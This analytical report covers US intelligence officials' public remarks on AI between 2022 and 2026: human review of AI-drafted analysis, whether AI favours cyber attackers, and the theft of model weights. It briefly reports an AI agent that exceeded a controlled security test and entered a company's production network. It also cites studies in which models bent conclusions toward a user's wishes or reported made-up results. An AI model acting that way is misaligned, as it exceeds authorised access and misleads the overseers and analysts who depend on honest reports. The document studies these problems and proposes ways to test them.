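# US intelligence leaders on artificial intelligence at the Aspen Security Forum

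## The forum and the intelligence officials who spoke there

The Aspen Security Forum is a four-day public conference on national security and foreign policy held every July in Aspen, Colorado. It has met annually since 2010, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Tune in for Special Broadcasts from the 2026 Aspen Security Forum* (2026). Cabinet members, generals, foreign ministers, company executives and, occasionally, the head of a spy agency answer questions on stage.

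The Aspen Strategy Group, a bipartisan body of former officials, legislators, academics, executives and journalists, organises the forum. The group grew out of a yearly meeting on arms control that the strategist Paul Doty started at the Aspen Institute in 1971. William Perry, Brent Scowcroft and Joseph Nye founded the group in 1984 and decided to keep its talks private and off the record. It still follows that rule for its own discussions, while the forum is public. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, chair the group. (He is a different man from William Burns, who ran the CIA from 2021 to 2025.) Anja Manuel is executive director of both the group and the forum.

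In a "fireside chat" at Aspen, one interviewer questions one guest for 15 to 45 minutes. A panel has two to four speakers and a moderator, and usually lasts 30 to 50 minutes. Most moderators are reporters or editors from outlets such as NBC, NPR and the *Financial Times*. The Aspen Security Forum (2025) posts videos and transcripts, and Aspen Public Radio, the local station, has broadcast sessions since 2013 (*Tune in for special broadcasts from the 2025 Aspen Security Forum*, 2025). The moderator picks the questions, so a guest may leave a subject alone only because nobody asked about it.

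### The four agencies and what AI means to them

The CIA gathers intelligence abroad, largely from human sources, analyses it for the president and other policymakers, and carries out covert action. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It belongs to the Defense Department, and its director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations on computer networks. The ODNI coordinates the intelligence community, and its head, the Director of National Intelligence, is the president's principal intelligence adviser. The FBI is primarily a federal investigative agency, but the part that hunts foreign spies and terrorists inside the United States belongs to the intelligence community.

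The NSA wants AI mostly because it collects far more than its staff can read or listen to. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects work that now takes days or weeks to go "much faster". The agency is also reorganizing, and one of its five new centres will deal with AI, according to anonymous sources cited in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). The others will cover China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. At the CIA, the director, John Ratcliffe, has stressed speed. In July 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported his remarks that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists.

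The ODNI's role in AI used to be coordination, but it grew in October 2026, when its director also took on the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The FBI mostly encounters AI when fraudsters use it or foreign intelligence services use it to deceive. The bureau's counterintelligence agents also investigate foreign services that try to steal the technology from American companies.

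These officials repeatedly use the terms "generative AI" and "frontier model". Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code on request. Older AI mostly sorted and labelled things, such as aircraft in a satellite photograph, whereas a generative system can also draft the report about the aircraft. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change quickly, so an official discussing the best AI in July 2023 meant something much weaker than what anyone can rent in December 2026.

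Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Developers produce them by training, which means running enormous amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until its outputs improve. Spies are interested in the weights because training a frontier model is extremely expensive, while copying the finished weights is cheap and lets whoever copies them run the model on their own computers, outside the developer's control.

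### Who came, 2022 to 2026

Only two sitting officials from the four agencies appear on the forum's July programmes over these five years, and only one was there for a session about AI. The table also includes several former officials and a sitting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon and is not one of the four. It leaves out two former CIA directors, Robert Gates (on the programme in 2022, 2024 and 2025) and Mike Pompeo (2023), whom the forum billed by their later cabinet posts.

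| Year | Speaker | Office at the time | Session | Did AI come up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | William Burns | CIA director | Interview with Andrea Mitchell of NBC News, 20 July | No |
| 2023 | William Burns | CIA director | Interview with Mary Louise Kelly of NPR, 20 July | Unclear from the programme |
| 2023 | Rob Joyce | NSA director of cybersecurity | "Democracy, Security, and Artificial Intelligence", 20 July | Yes, it was the subject |
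| 2024 | Jeffrey Kruse | DIA director | Panel on space, 17 July | Unclear from the programme |
| 2024 | John McLaughlin and Beth Sanner | None (former acting CIA director; former ODNI deputy director) | Panel on threats, 18 July | Unclear from the programme |
| 2025 | Rob Joyce | None (former NSA director of cybersecurity) | Panel on cyber intelligence, 16 July | Unclear from the programme |
| 2025 | David Petraeus | None (former CIA director) | "Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era", 18 July; also a Middle East session | AI is in the title of one session |
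| 2026 | Timothy Haugh | None (former NSA director) | "Agents of Change: AI Diffusion, Digital Sovereignty, and Security", 16 July; also a session on innovation, 17 July | AI is in the title of one session |

The ODNI and the FBI sent no sitting leader in any of the five years. The NSA is missing from the Aspen Security Forum's 2022 programme. In 2023 Joyce, who ran one NSA directorate rather than the whole agency, appeared on stage with Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, an hour before Burns's interview. The sessions the forum posted for 2024 include no sitting leader of any of the four agencies, and neither do its separate list of that year's speakers by office, its *2025 Agenda* (2025) or its *2026 Agenda* (2026). The one serving head of an intelligence service on the 2026 programme came from Estonia.

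AI remained on the programme. The 2022 AI panel had Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, Smith of Microsoft and Senator Mark Warner. In 2024 the speakers on AI came from Microsoft and OpenAI, and in 2025 one panel had people from Anthropic and OpenAI. So the companies that build the models have talked about AI and security at Aspen far more regularly than the agencies that use them. Joyce's half-hour session in 2023 is the only one in five years with both AI in its title and a sitting official from one of the four agencies on stage.

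Burns's silence on AI in 2022 probably means little, because Mitchell didn't ask him about it. The transcript, Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Director William J. Burns* (2022), shows that she asked about Ukraine, China, Iran, Afghanistan, the unexplained illnesses known as Havana syndrome, and climate change. The interview also took place four months before the release of ChatGPT, which made generative AI widely discussed.

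A programme is also only a plan, so the entries in the table, apart from Burns's 2022 interview, are evidence of who was due to speak. For 2025, Aspen Public Radio listed Senator John Cornyn on the Senate panel and Nicholas Burns on the China panel, but the forum's own agenda lists neither man on those panels. The table also leaves out an edition the forum held in Washington.

### The Pentagon's withdrawal and the wider retreat

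On Monday 14 July 2025, the day before that year's forum opened, the Defense Department pulled its senior officials from the programme. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said they would not take part because the forum's values "do not align with the values of the DoD". Another spokesperson, Kingsley Wilson, told the outlet Just the News that the event "promotes the evil of globalism". She said the department would not legitimise an organisation that had invited former officials she blamed for failure at home and chaos abroad. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reposted the headline with the comment "Correct."

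The organisers replied that they had welcomed senior officials of both parties for more than a decade and had invited several cabinet-level members of the Trump administration that year. Axios' *Pentagon abruptly withdraws from Aspen Security Forum* (2025) reported that the organisers were sorry to lose the Pentagon's speakers and would still welcome them if they changed their minds.

The order removed at least one intelligence chief from the forum's program. Kruse, then still head of the DIA, had been due to appear on a panel about the evolution of warfare. Jewish Insider's *Pentagon yanks officials from bipartisan Aspen forum* (2025) reported that many had hoped to hear him discuss his agency's leaked assessment of the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

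This episode cannot explain the whole gap in the table. Of the four agencies, only the NSA answers to the Pentagon, so an order from Hegseth cannot by itself account for the absence of the CIA, the ODNI and the FBI. No sitting leader from any of the four was on the programme in 2024 either, under a different president and a year before anyone at the Pentagon objected. The administration also still had officials on the agenda after the objection, with its hostage envoy, Adam Boehler, in 2025 and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in 2026.

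In *What's not being said at the intelligence summit*, the journalist Ingber (2026) writes that many Trump officials have shunned the big security conferences since 2025. Officials did appear at the event she was covering, the Intelligence & National Security Summit, an industry gathering held in August 2026, but she found their self-censorship "palpable". She could not recall any of them mentioning Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping on stage, whereas in 2022 the CIA's deputy director had discussed Putin's appetite for risk at the same event. No national security journalists shared the stage with the officials, which she attributes to the officials' nerves. This is one attendee's commentary, and she acknowledges that Biden's officials also feared hard questions.

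She writes that officials found it easier to talk about "transformational AI and how the human fits in" than about wars and adversaries. If she is right, the agencies may talk about AI so much in public partly because the subject is safe, in which case the amount they say is a poor guide to how high AI ranks among their concerns.

### Who heads the agencies now, and where they speak

Ratcliffe was still CIA director on 5 December 2026, when Bret Baier of Fox News interviewed him at the Reagan National Defense Forum in Simi Valley, California. PBS News' *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026) described the interview as "rare".

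Army General Joshua Rudd has led the NSA and Cyber Command since 20 March 2026. Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026) reports that the NSA has lost nearly 2,000 staff since Donald Trump returned to office.

Jay Clayton, whom the Senate confirmed in July 2026, is the Director of National Intelligence and heads the ODNI. He followed Tulsi Gabbard after an unsettled interval. In *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants*, O'Neill (2026) wrote in June about Bill Pulte's appointment as acting director, while Ingber names Aaron Lukas, a career intelligence officer, as the acting director after Gabbard left. With that much turnover, it would be unwise to treat any one director's remarks as the ODNI's settled view.

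Kash Patel was the head of the FBI as of 31 October, according to *Michigan man charged threatening to kill Patel* (Hallas, 2026).

These leaders find Congress the hardest venue to avoid and have more choice about conferences. Rudd testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 28 April 2026, and Patel appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 15 September for an oversight hearing, which the Washington Examiner's *WATCH LIVE* (2026) covered. Ingber heard second-hand that Gabbard, Lukas and Patel had each been due to speak at the August summit but that none did, and that Clayton never committed to a keynote.

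### What a public remark can show

Intelligence officials may say in public only what is unclassified, and their agencies ordinarily review prepared remarks beforehand. In live interviews, officials have to judge for themselves what they may say, and they tend to say much less than the rules allow. At the Reagan forum, Baier raised with CIA director Ratcliffe the possibility that smugglers had got advanced American computer chips into China. Ratcliffe said he would rather not give "a classified answer" in public, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *CIA Chief*. He added that the CIA had identified security concerns and made policymakers aware of them. His answer is decent evidence that the agency is watching the matter, but not evidence of what it has found.

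Former officials can give their opinions more frankly, but they speak only for themselves and may know little about what their old agencies do now. They also have business interests. The forum's agendas list Petraeus as a partner at the investment firm KKR, Joyce as founder of Joyce Cyber and Haugh as founder of The Haugh Way. Joyce's 2025 listing does not mention the NSA, where he worked for over 34 years, according to the speaker biography that Oakes (2025) posted.

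The sessions are also short. Burns flew in about an hour before his 2022 interview, covered half a dozen crises in some 40 minutes, and flew straight out again. On a 30-minute panel with two guests, each has perhaps 15 minutes to talk about AI. That is too little time to set out a policy, and a phrase that sounds like doctrine may be something the speaker thought of on the spot.

The wording of the Aspen transcripts is not always reliable. The 2022 transcript appears to be uncorrected output from speech-recognition software. Readers can easily correct some of its errors, such as "Vuitton" for Putin and "inflammation space" for information space, but others could mislead them. It prints under Burns's name a question that Mitchell evidently asked, about whether China was giving Russia material support. It also has Burns saying that "you can meet with" Havana syndrome sufferers and not take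 their experience very seriously, where the context makes it plain that he said "can't". Any quotation that depends on a single word is worth checking against the video first.

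## How much of an analyst's work AI should do

At Aspen on 20 July 2023, Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, said the agency had used AI for a number of years, but the AI never "issues a report or makes a decision on its own". He said it made people faster and more accurate and let them cover more ground, but people made "the ultimate decision". The quotations are from the transcript of his session with Brad Smith of Microsoft, *Democracy, Security, and Artificial Intelligence* (Aspen Security Forum, 2023).

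This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve a machine's output before it takes effect. Smith wanted humans "in the loop or on the loop". With a human on the loop, the machine acts without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can step in. He made an exception for cyber defence, where he wants AI to respond at machine speed, and described an attack on a Ukrainian shipping company that AI responded to before any person had seen it. Joyce was firmer about his own agency than about the general principle. On the principle, he said government and industry had started to think about whether there are places that need a human in the loop.

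William Burns, then CIA director, spoke at Aspen the same day. He said using new technology would "make or break" the CIA. He didn't name AI in that answer, but he had earlier that month in a lecture at Ditchley Park in England. He later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that analysts needed AI models to digest huge amounts of information, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). This supports using AI to read material but leaves open whether it should also do analysts' writing.

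### The CIA's AI "co-workers"

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, went much further on 9 April 2026 at a Washington event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. He said the CIA would have AI "co-workers" built into all of its analytic platforms within a couple of years. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but would help them draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against the profession's standards. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) and the CIA will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

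Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much of that report was AI's work. Politico, in an article reposted by Simple News Channel (2026), called it "autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the same claim. But the host's write-up, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, calls it "AI-assisted". Only an autonomous report would clearly break the rule Joyce described at the NSA. Legal Tech Monitor (2026), an attendee's rather excited account, places the report in the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies. If so, the report may have only recorded what a source said, without assessing what it meant, which would be a smaller step.

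John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington on 30 June 2026 that he was reorganising the agency to adopt technology faster. He had turned the Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure and has no offensive cyber or open-source duties. The agency was also standardising its data so officers could find more in it. Buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment. Ratcliffe's goal is six months for most purchases, and he counted nearly 400 purchases in half a year.

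Ratcliffe also said that the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". Near the end, he said that good intelligence needs good judgement and that "only people can decide which path to follow", according to the prepared text the CIA posted as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). The text contains a commitment to human decision-making but no plan for overseeing the AI, including who would check its output, how often, and what would count as a failure serious enough to correct.

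None of these officials wants AI to make the final decisions. Ellis said that "human beings are the ones making key decisions". *Will AI replace human workers?* (Combs, 2025) reports that Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, insisted in September 2025 that humans stay "in the loop".

Joyce and Ellis differ on AI's role in drafting. In Joyce's account, AI helps a person who then produces the report, while in Ellis's, AI helps write the key judgments and the analyst corrects them. Key judgments are an assessment's main conclusions, and a busy policymaker may read little else. The difference comes partly from the agencies' work, since much of the NSA's reporting conveys what foreigners said to each other, while CIA analysts have to judge what it means. Joyce was also describing what the NSA did in 2023, with much weaker AI, whereas Ellis was describing what he hopes to have.

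President Trump's 2026 memo on AI for the national security agencies didn't directly specify how much human involvement AI requires, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). The same report describes a Pentagon plan to let AI initiate action in selecting battle targets while humans monitor it. The plan would move humans, who have taken the first step until now, from "in the loop" to "on the loop," though choosing targets is a different job from writing reports.

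### One intercepted call, from recording to report

Suppose the NSA records a phone call in Persian in which one officer tells another that a shipment of missile fuel will not leave on Thursday. Software first transcribes the call and translates it into English. Ewbank (2024), a former head of digital innovation at the CIA, wrote that the CIA already uses AI for transcription and translation. If the software drops the "not", as happened to Burns's "can't" in the forum's 2022 transcript, any analysis that relies on the translation will be wrong.

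The call then has to stand out from a vast number of others. David Imbordino, who now has Joyce's old job, told the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in September 2026 that with AI "we could triage so much more" and get "to the nuggets" sooner, DiMolfetta reported. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, had said in late August that the agency wants access to a wide range of models.

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told an Amazon Web Services summit on 10 June 2025 that going through 10,000 hours of media used to take eight people 48 hours, and that with AI it took one person one hour (ODNI, *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit*, 2025). Her stated aim was to free analysts and collectors for "the things that only they can do". Eight people working 48 hours each is 384 hours of work, so even the old method meant covering about 26 hours of media per hour, presumably by skimming.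 With AI, one person is responsible for all 10,000 hours but can look only at the tiny part the software picks out. The rest goes unreviewed unless someone goes back to look at it.

Her successor, Jay Clayton, chairs the administration's AI task force in his White House role, and the task force is trying to get AI companies to behave responsibly under current law (Gold, 2026, *The national intelligence chief steering AI*).

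After an NSA employee issues a report on the call, a CIA analyst might combine it with satellite pictures and a spy's account to write an assessment of whether the missiles are about to move.

| Step | Officials who place AI here | Human approval they described |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing and translating the call | Ellis; Ewbank, as a former official | None |
| Sorting it from the rest | Imbordino, Gabbard, Ellis | None, though Ellis has AI flag trends for analysts to review |
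| Issuing the NSA's report | None (Joyce ruled it out in 2023) | A person decides |
| Drafting the CIA's key judgments | Ellis | The analyst does "the thinking" |
| Checking the draft against the standards | Ellis | None specific to this step |
| Deciding what goes to policymakers | None | People make the key decisions (Ellis, and more generally Ratcliffe) |

Most of the approvals come at the end. Taken literally, Joyce's rule would also cover sorting, because ranking a call last is a decision. But he did not indicate that a person approves each of these decisions, and there is too much material for anyone to do so.

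The written rules are looser than what the leaders said in their speeches. Under ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive for the whole intelligence community, staff "remain responsible and accountable" for analysis that uses AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject its findings "when appropriate". Agencies must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless security prevents it. Nothing in this part of the directive requires a person to approve each output, which would be stricter than requiring that staff be able to reject it. The directive dates from January 2025 and relies on a Biden memorandum, so Trump's memo may have made parts of it out of date.

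### Whether review means much when AI writes the draft

Ellis's plan depends heavily on whether analysts catch AI's mistakes as reliably as they catch a colleague's. If they do, AI drafting saves time without adding many errors, but if they approve most drafts with little scrutiny, human approval does little to prevent mistakes.

The intelligence community already has standards for finished analysis. ODNI's *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, timely and independent of politics, to draw on all available sources, and to meet nine "tradecraft" standards. Among other things, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumption, and consider other explanations. The standards grew out of a law that incorporated the findings of the commissions on the September 11 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction (McMahon 2024). Those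 commissions examined failures of human analysis, so a draft shouldn't be assumed safe just because a person wrote it.

Some of the rules are easy for software to check. "Likely" has to mean a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" 80 to 95 percent. An analyst must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. But a draft could pass every formal check despite the missing "not", and no program can tell from the draft alone whether the missile shipment should be called "likely" or "roughly even chance". Somebody has to go back to the call, the pictures and any evidence that points the other way.

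There is still a good case for AI drafting. AI can read far more of the available sources than an analyst can, and it can produce rival explanations on demand. According to SCSP's summary of Ellis's speech, officers would spend the time they save on critical thinking and mentoring. Fortune reported an encouraging early result from a Silicon Valley contractor that used AI on unclassified data about illicit Chinese fentanyl trafficking, before the boom in generative AI. Compared with human-only analysis, it found twice as many companies and 400 percent more people engaged in illegal or suspicious activity. Those figures count every name flagged, though, and the list's value depends on how many were flagged correctly.

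Ellis's plan depends on areas that have had little research. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than 20 raised concerns about hallucination, in which AI makes up plausible statements, but only one had measured it from start to finish in an open-source intelligence system. That study reported a rate of 4 percent, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. The review found plenty of work on collection and analysis but much less on verification, reporting and decision support.

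They also describe two tests with seemingly conflicting results. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91 percent, while 30 human experts averaged 72 percent. But when other researchers had models do an analyst's work (sort incoming material, investigate, then write a report), none produced reports that analysts would accept. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and today's models are far stronger, so I would not use either result to judge current ability. The gap between the results is more useful, because it suggests that how well a model answers questions is a poor guide to how well it writes reports. Palmieri and colleagues conclude that for now AI should support collection and triage while analysts keep responsibility for verification and reporting, which is closer to Joyce's view than to Ellis's.

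The reviewer's job gets harder when the AI leans toward what its user wants. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 frontier models on synthetic data with a planted right answer, both under neutral conditions and under pressure to reach a particular conclusion. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most likely to shift under pressure. The task was data analysis, which is less messy than an intelligence assessment, but the result bears directly on the rules about objectivity and politics. An analyst who knows what conclusion the boss hopes for could get a well-written draft that supports it, perhaps without noticing how the wording of the request had shaped the draft, and using a more capable model might not help.

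It also matters how much of the AI's work a reviewer can see. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) had AI systems analyse data under five sets of instructions, ranging from neutral to openly seeking confirmation. In pilot runs, some systems wrote confident reports with entirely made-up results. The study then had another AI audit the full record of each run, including the code and intermediate outputs, which was needed to verify that the reported numbers matched the actual computations. A CIA reviewer who sees only polished prose would be much less able than that auditor to detect made-up results.

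Analysts may also become worse at reviewing AI output as they get used to it. Speakers at the SCSP summit worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's confident output. Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost* warns that regular use of generative AI may gradually erode the thinking skills national security staff need. If that happens, the analysts reviewing AI drafts in ten years will have had less practice writing their own. This is a plausible worry rather than a measured effect on intelligence analysts.

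### A trial that could settle it

An agency needs to compare how many serious errors survive review when AI writes the draft and when a person does. It could take old questions whose answers it now knows and randomly assign analysts to three groups. The first group would write from the raw material without AI, and the second would correct an AI draft. The third would write down its own conclusions before seeing the AI's, which would show whether reading the draft first causes more errors to survive.

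The organisers would plant errors in some of the human and AI drafts, such as a mistranslation, an unsourced claim, or the omission of a report that contradicts the conclusion. Graders would then score every assessment against the ICD 203 standards without knowing which group had produced it, and the organisers would record how long each assessment took.

Whether AI drafting reduces errors can depend on how many of them analysts catch. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI draft makes 50 factual statements and 4 percent are wrong, which is two errors per draft. Analysts who catch nine errors in ten would let through an average of one in every five reports, while those who catch half would let through one per report. If human drafts start with one error and reviewers catch half of those, one gets through in every two reports. Reports drafted by AI would therefore have fewer errors than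 those drafted by humans in the first case and more in the second.

Sorting needs a separate test because a reviewer of a finished draft can't notice a call that never reached the analyst. Linguists could check a random sample of the items the software set aside and count how many should have reached the analyst.

Much of what the trial would need already exists. ICD 203 requires each agency to evaluate its finished analysis against the directive's standards and report to the ODNI every year, and ICD 505 calls for periodic audits of AI. A significant drawback is that the trial would take experienced analysts away from current work. The reports would have to stay secret, but an agency could probably publish the error rates without revealing what the reports were about.

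## Whether AI favours attackers, and how to protect AI models from theft

At Aspen in July 2023, Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, predicted that AI would give a "huge advantage to the defense", at least in the near term. Among his reasons were that defenders have far more resources than criminals and other small groups, and that AI can detect intrusions at scale, including those that use AI. According to the Aspen Security Forum transcript, he added that defenders were already using such tools.

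Brad Smith of Microsoft, who shared the stage, said that when Microsoft sees an attack, it writes code that recognises the malicious software and sends that code to the devices enrolled in its protection service, which then block the software. After attacking one victim, the attacker can no longer use that tool against Microsoft's other customers. Smith thought defence had so far beaten offence in the cyber war over Ukraine.

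Joyce's point about resources is weaker than his point about detection because it compares defenders with criminals. He could be right about ransomware gangs and still be wrong about China, whose intelligence services are large. Earlier in the session, he had discussed a Chinese intrusion into State and Commerce Department email. He was more disturbed that Chinese hackers were also placing themselves inside American infrastructure, where they could be useful in a conflict over Taiwan.

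### What Joyce said two years later

Joyce returned to Aspen on 16 July 2025 as a former official. The moderator, David Sanger of *The New York Times*, asked whether AI would fix America's poor record of installing the patches that software makers issue. Joyce said AI would make the problem worse. An AI that writes working software has to be able to debug it, and it can use the same skill to find flaws in other people's software that hackers can exploit.

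Joyce gave three pieces of evidence in Aspen Security Forum's *Cyber Intelligence* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4, which he called GPT-4o (a later model), had produced working attacks for 87 percent of a set of published flaws when given a description of each. An AI system, evidently XBOW although the transcript says "Expo", had reached the top of the leaderboard at HackerOne, a company through which outsiders test clients' defences with permission. An AI had also finished in the top 5 percent against 400 human teams in a hacking contest in March 2025.

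The first result concerns flaws that were already published, so it shows how well attackers can exploit disclosed flaws but little about how well they can find new ones. The system on the leaderboard tested companies on their behalf. Joyce acknowledged that none of the three was a hostile operation. He borrowed the phrase "AI before times" to describe a period when the capabilities had appeared but hostile operations using them had not.

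He still thought offence had "a tremendous advantage", but he made this conditional on who uses AI. A defender who uses it beats an attacker who doesn't, and an attacker who uses it beats people who haven't first used it to find their own flaws. He didn't say who wins when both sides use it equally well, which matters most as the tools spread. His reversal is smaller than it sounds, because in 2023 he was counting on defenders to use AI on a larger scale, and in 2025 he was warning of what happens if they don't.

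By August 2026, Joyce could cite an intrusion into a real network. An agent running on an OpenAI model had reportedly gone beyond a controlled security test and entered parts of the production network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Joyce called this a "watershed moment", according to *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations* (Jamison, 2026). Dave Luber, another former NSA cybersecurity chief, also warned about advanced AI. The incident is better evidence than a contest, but a single case can't show how often an alert defender would stop such an agent.

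### Other former NSA leaders

Timothy Haugh, a former NSA director, spoke at Aspen on 16 July 2026 alongside Talal Al Kaissi of the Emirati AI company G42 (Aspen Security Forum, 2026). The session's title in the forum's agenda includes AI diffusion and digital sovereignty as well as security.

Haugh had addressed hacking more directly that March at the RSA Conference, an annual cybersecurity gathering in San Francisco. He said that cooperation with private companies gives the United States an "incredible intelligence advantage", but that China has built similar capabilities and got inside critical infrastructure. As director, he had encouraged policymakers to debate more offensive responses.

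Three other former directors joined him. Keith Alexander worried about how the country was confronting China, particularly in AI. Paul Nakasone said the government's outreach to companies had weakened, and Mike Rogers complained that the country had no major cyber legislation. In CyberScoop's *Former NSA chiefs worry American offensive edge in cybersecurity is slipping* (2026), none of the four says whether AI favours attackers. Their complaints are still relevant to the question, because better tools do little to help defenders if they never hear about the threat.

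Nakasone has also called for "persistent defense", in which organisations continually improve their code instead of reacting to each incident. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* pairs his remark with a forecast by Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant. Mandia expects AI agents to handle both attack and defence within five years, with few people involved in either.

### Ratcliffe's "digital nuclear weapons"

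CIA director John Ratcliffe made a much more alarming comparison in his speech to the Amazon Web Services conference on 30 June 2026. He said he had discussed frontier models with many of the president's security and economic advisers, and that it would not be misplaced to call the models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The remark is good evidence of how seriously Ratcliffe takes these models, but the prepared text that the CIA posted doesn't name a model or describe a capability, so readers can learn little from it about what the models can do.

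Frontier AI models resemble nuclear weapons in that few organisations can build them and governments want to keep the best ones from their rivals. But anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, while every warhead needs its own uranium or plutonium. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which can't shield a city from attack, a model that finds software flaws can also help to repair them.

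The nuclear comparison is also weak on deterrence. Joyce told the 2025 panel that hacking doesn't deter an enemy by itself. He said that when Chinese hackers got into American infrastructure and telephone networks, the United States got angry and began to push back rather than cower. A government that took the nuclear comparison literally might expect too much from threats and spend too little on repairs.

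Officials have said much more about Chinese hacking than about China's use of AI in it. Joyce described the Chinese campaigns Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon without crediting AI for their success. Witnesses at a House hearing in June 2026 said AI had made sophisticated attacks easier for malicious actors, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI cybersecurity leaders stress the need for US leadership* (2026). In a December warning, the NSA and two other government bodies forecast "inevitable widespread use" of AI by criminals and adversaries. Anthropic gave a more specific account in November 2025, when it disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

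### Repairing flaws before someone exploits them

Whether AI favours attackers depends mainly on whether finding software flaws faster helps the people who repair them or the people who exploit them first. After a flaw is found, the software's maker has to write and test a fix, and then every customer has to install it. An attacker needs only one customer who hasn't installed it, and can use the published fix as a clue to where the flaw was.

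Suppose, hypothetically, that a company issues a fix for a software flaw today. A bank installs it in 10 days and a small water utility in 50. If attackers need 30 days to work out an attack from the fix, the bank is safe and the utility is vulnerable for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the bank is vulnerable for 9 days and the utility for 49. Finding and fixing more flaws would then put both at greater risk, because each fix reveals a flaw that attackers can use until the fix is installed. But if fixes install automatically within a day, neither is vulnerable, and finding more flaws leaves fewer for attackers to use.

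AI could therefore favour defenders at a large cloud company that patches its own machines, and attackers almost everywhere else. Jenna Ben-Yehuda of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the 2025 Aspen panel that AI might leave small businesses "way left behind". Johan Gerber of Mastercard said on the same panel that criminals share successful attack methods within minutes.

In July 2026 Microsoft released a record number of fixes on "Patch Day", its regular date for issuing them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Vulns + AI = Oh My! From Sandbox Escapes to Record Patches* (2026) presents the surge as an example of AI reshaping cybersecurity, and mentions a new federal clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. The record suggests that the discovery of flaws is speeding up, but the benefit depends on how many customers installed the fixes, and how soon. A useful statistic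 would be the share of machines still unpatched when the first attack on each flaw appears. If that share falls as AI improves, Joyce's 2023 view was right. Until someone shows that it is falling, his 2025 view is safer to plan on, at least for organisations that patch slowly.

### What a thief gains from model weights

A stolen model runs outside its developer's control, so the developer can't see how the thief uses it or cut off access. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, including any limits on hacking that the developer imposes on customers. But the thief still needs expensive chips to run the model at scale and doesn't automatically learn how to build the next one. The stolen model also loses value quickly as newer models overtake it.

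Joyce said in 2023 that he worried about loss of control. He said the government had contacted AI developers to make sure that nobody stole their models and used them without the controls a company like Microsoft would impose. He had both hostile countries and criminal groups in mind.

Rivals can get some of the benefit of stolen weights through distillation, which means asking someone else's model many questions and training their own model on the answers. The White House and major American AI companies have accused Chinese firms of doing this covertly, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Better security for the weights wouldn't prevent this, because distillation only requires using the model as a customer would.

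Employees can also steal secrets. On 22 April 2026 a former CIA officer told the Senate Judiciary Committee about a Google engineer who stole AI secrets for China and used them to build a company (Macias, 2026, *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*).

The FBI has long accused China of this kind of theft. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023 that China had built its AI programme on stolen intellectual property and data. IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* reports that David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee in 2026 that China's campaign for American technology combines hacking and human spies with academic collaboration and commercial investment. If he is right, an AI company that protects only its computers is still vulnerable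 to the other methods.

### Who protects the AI companies

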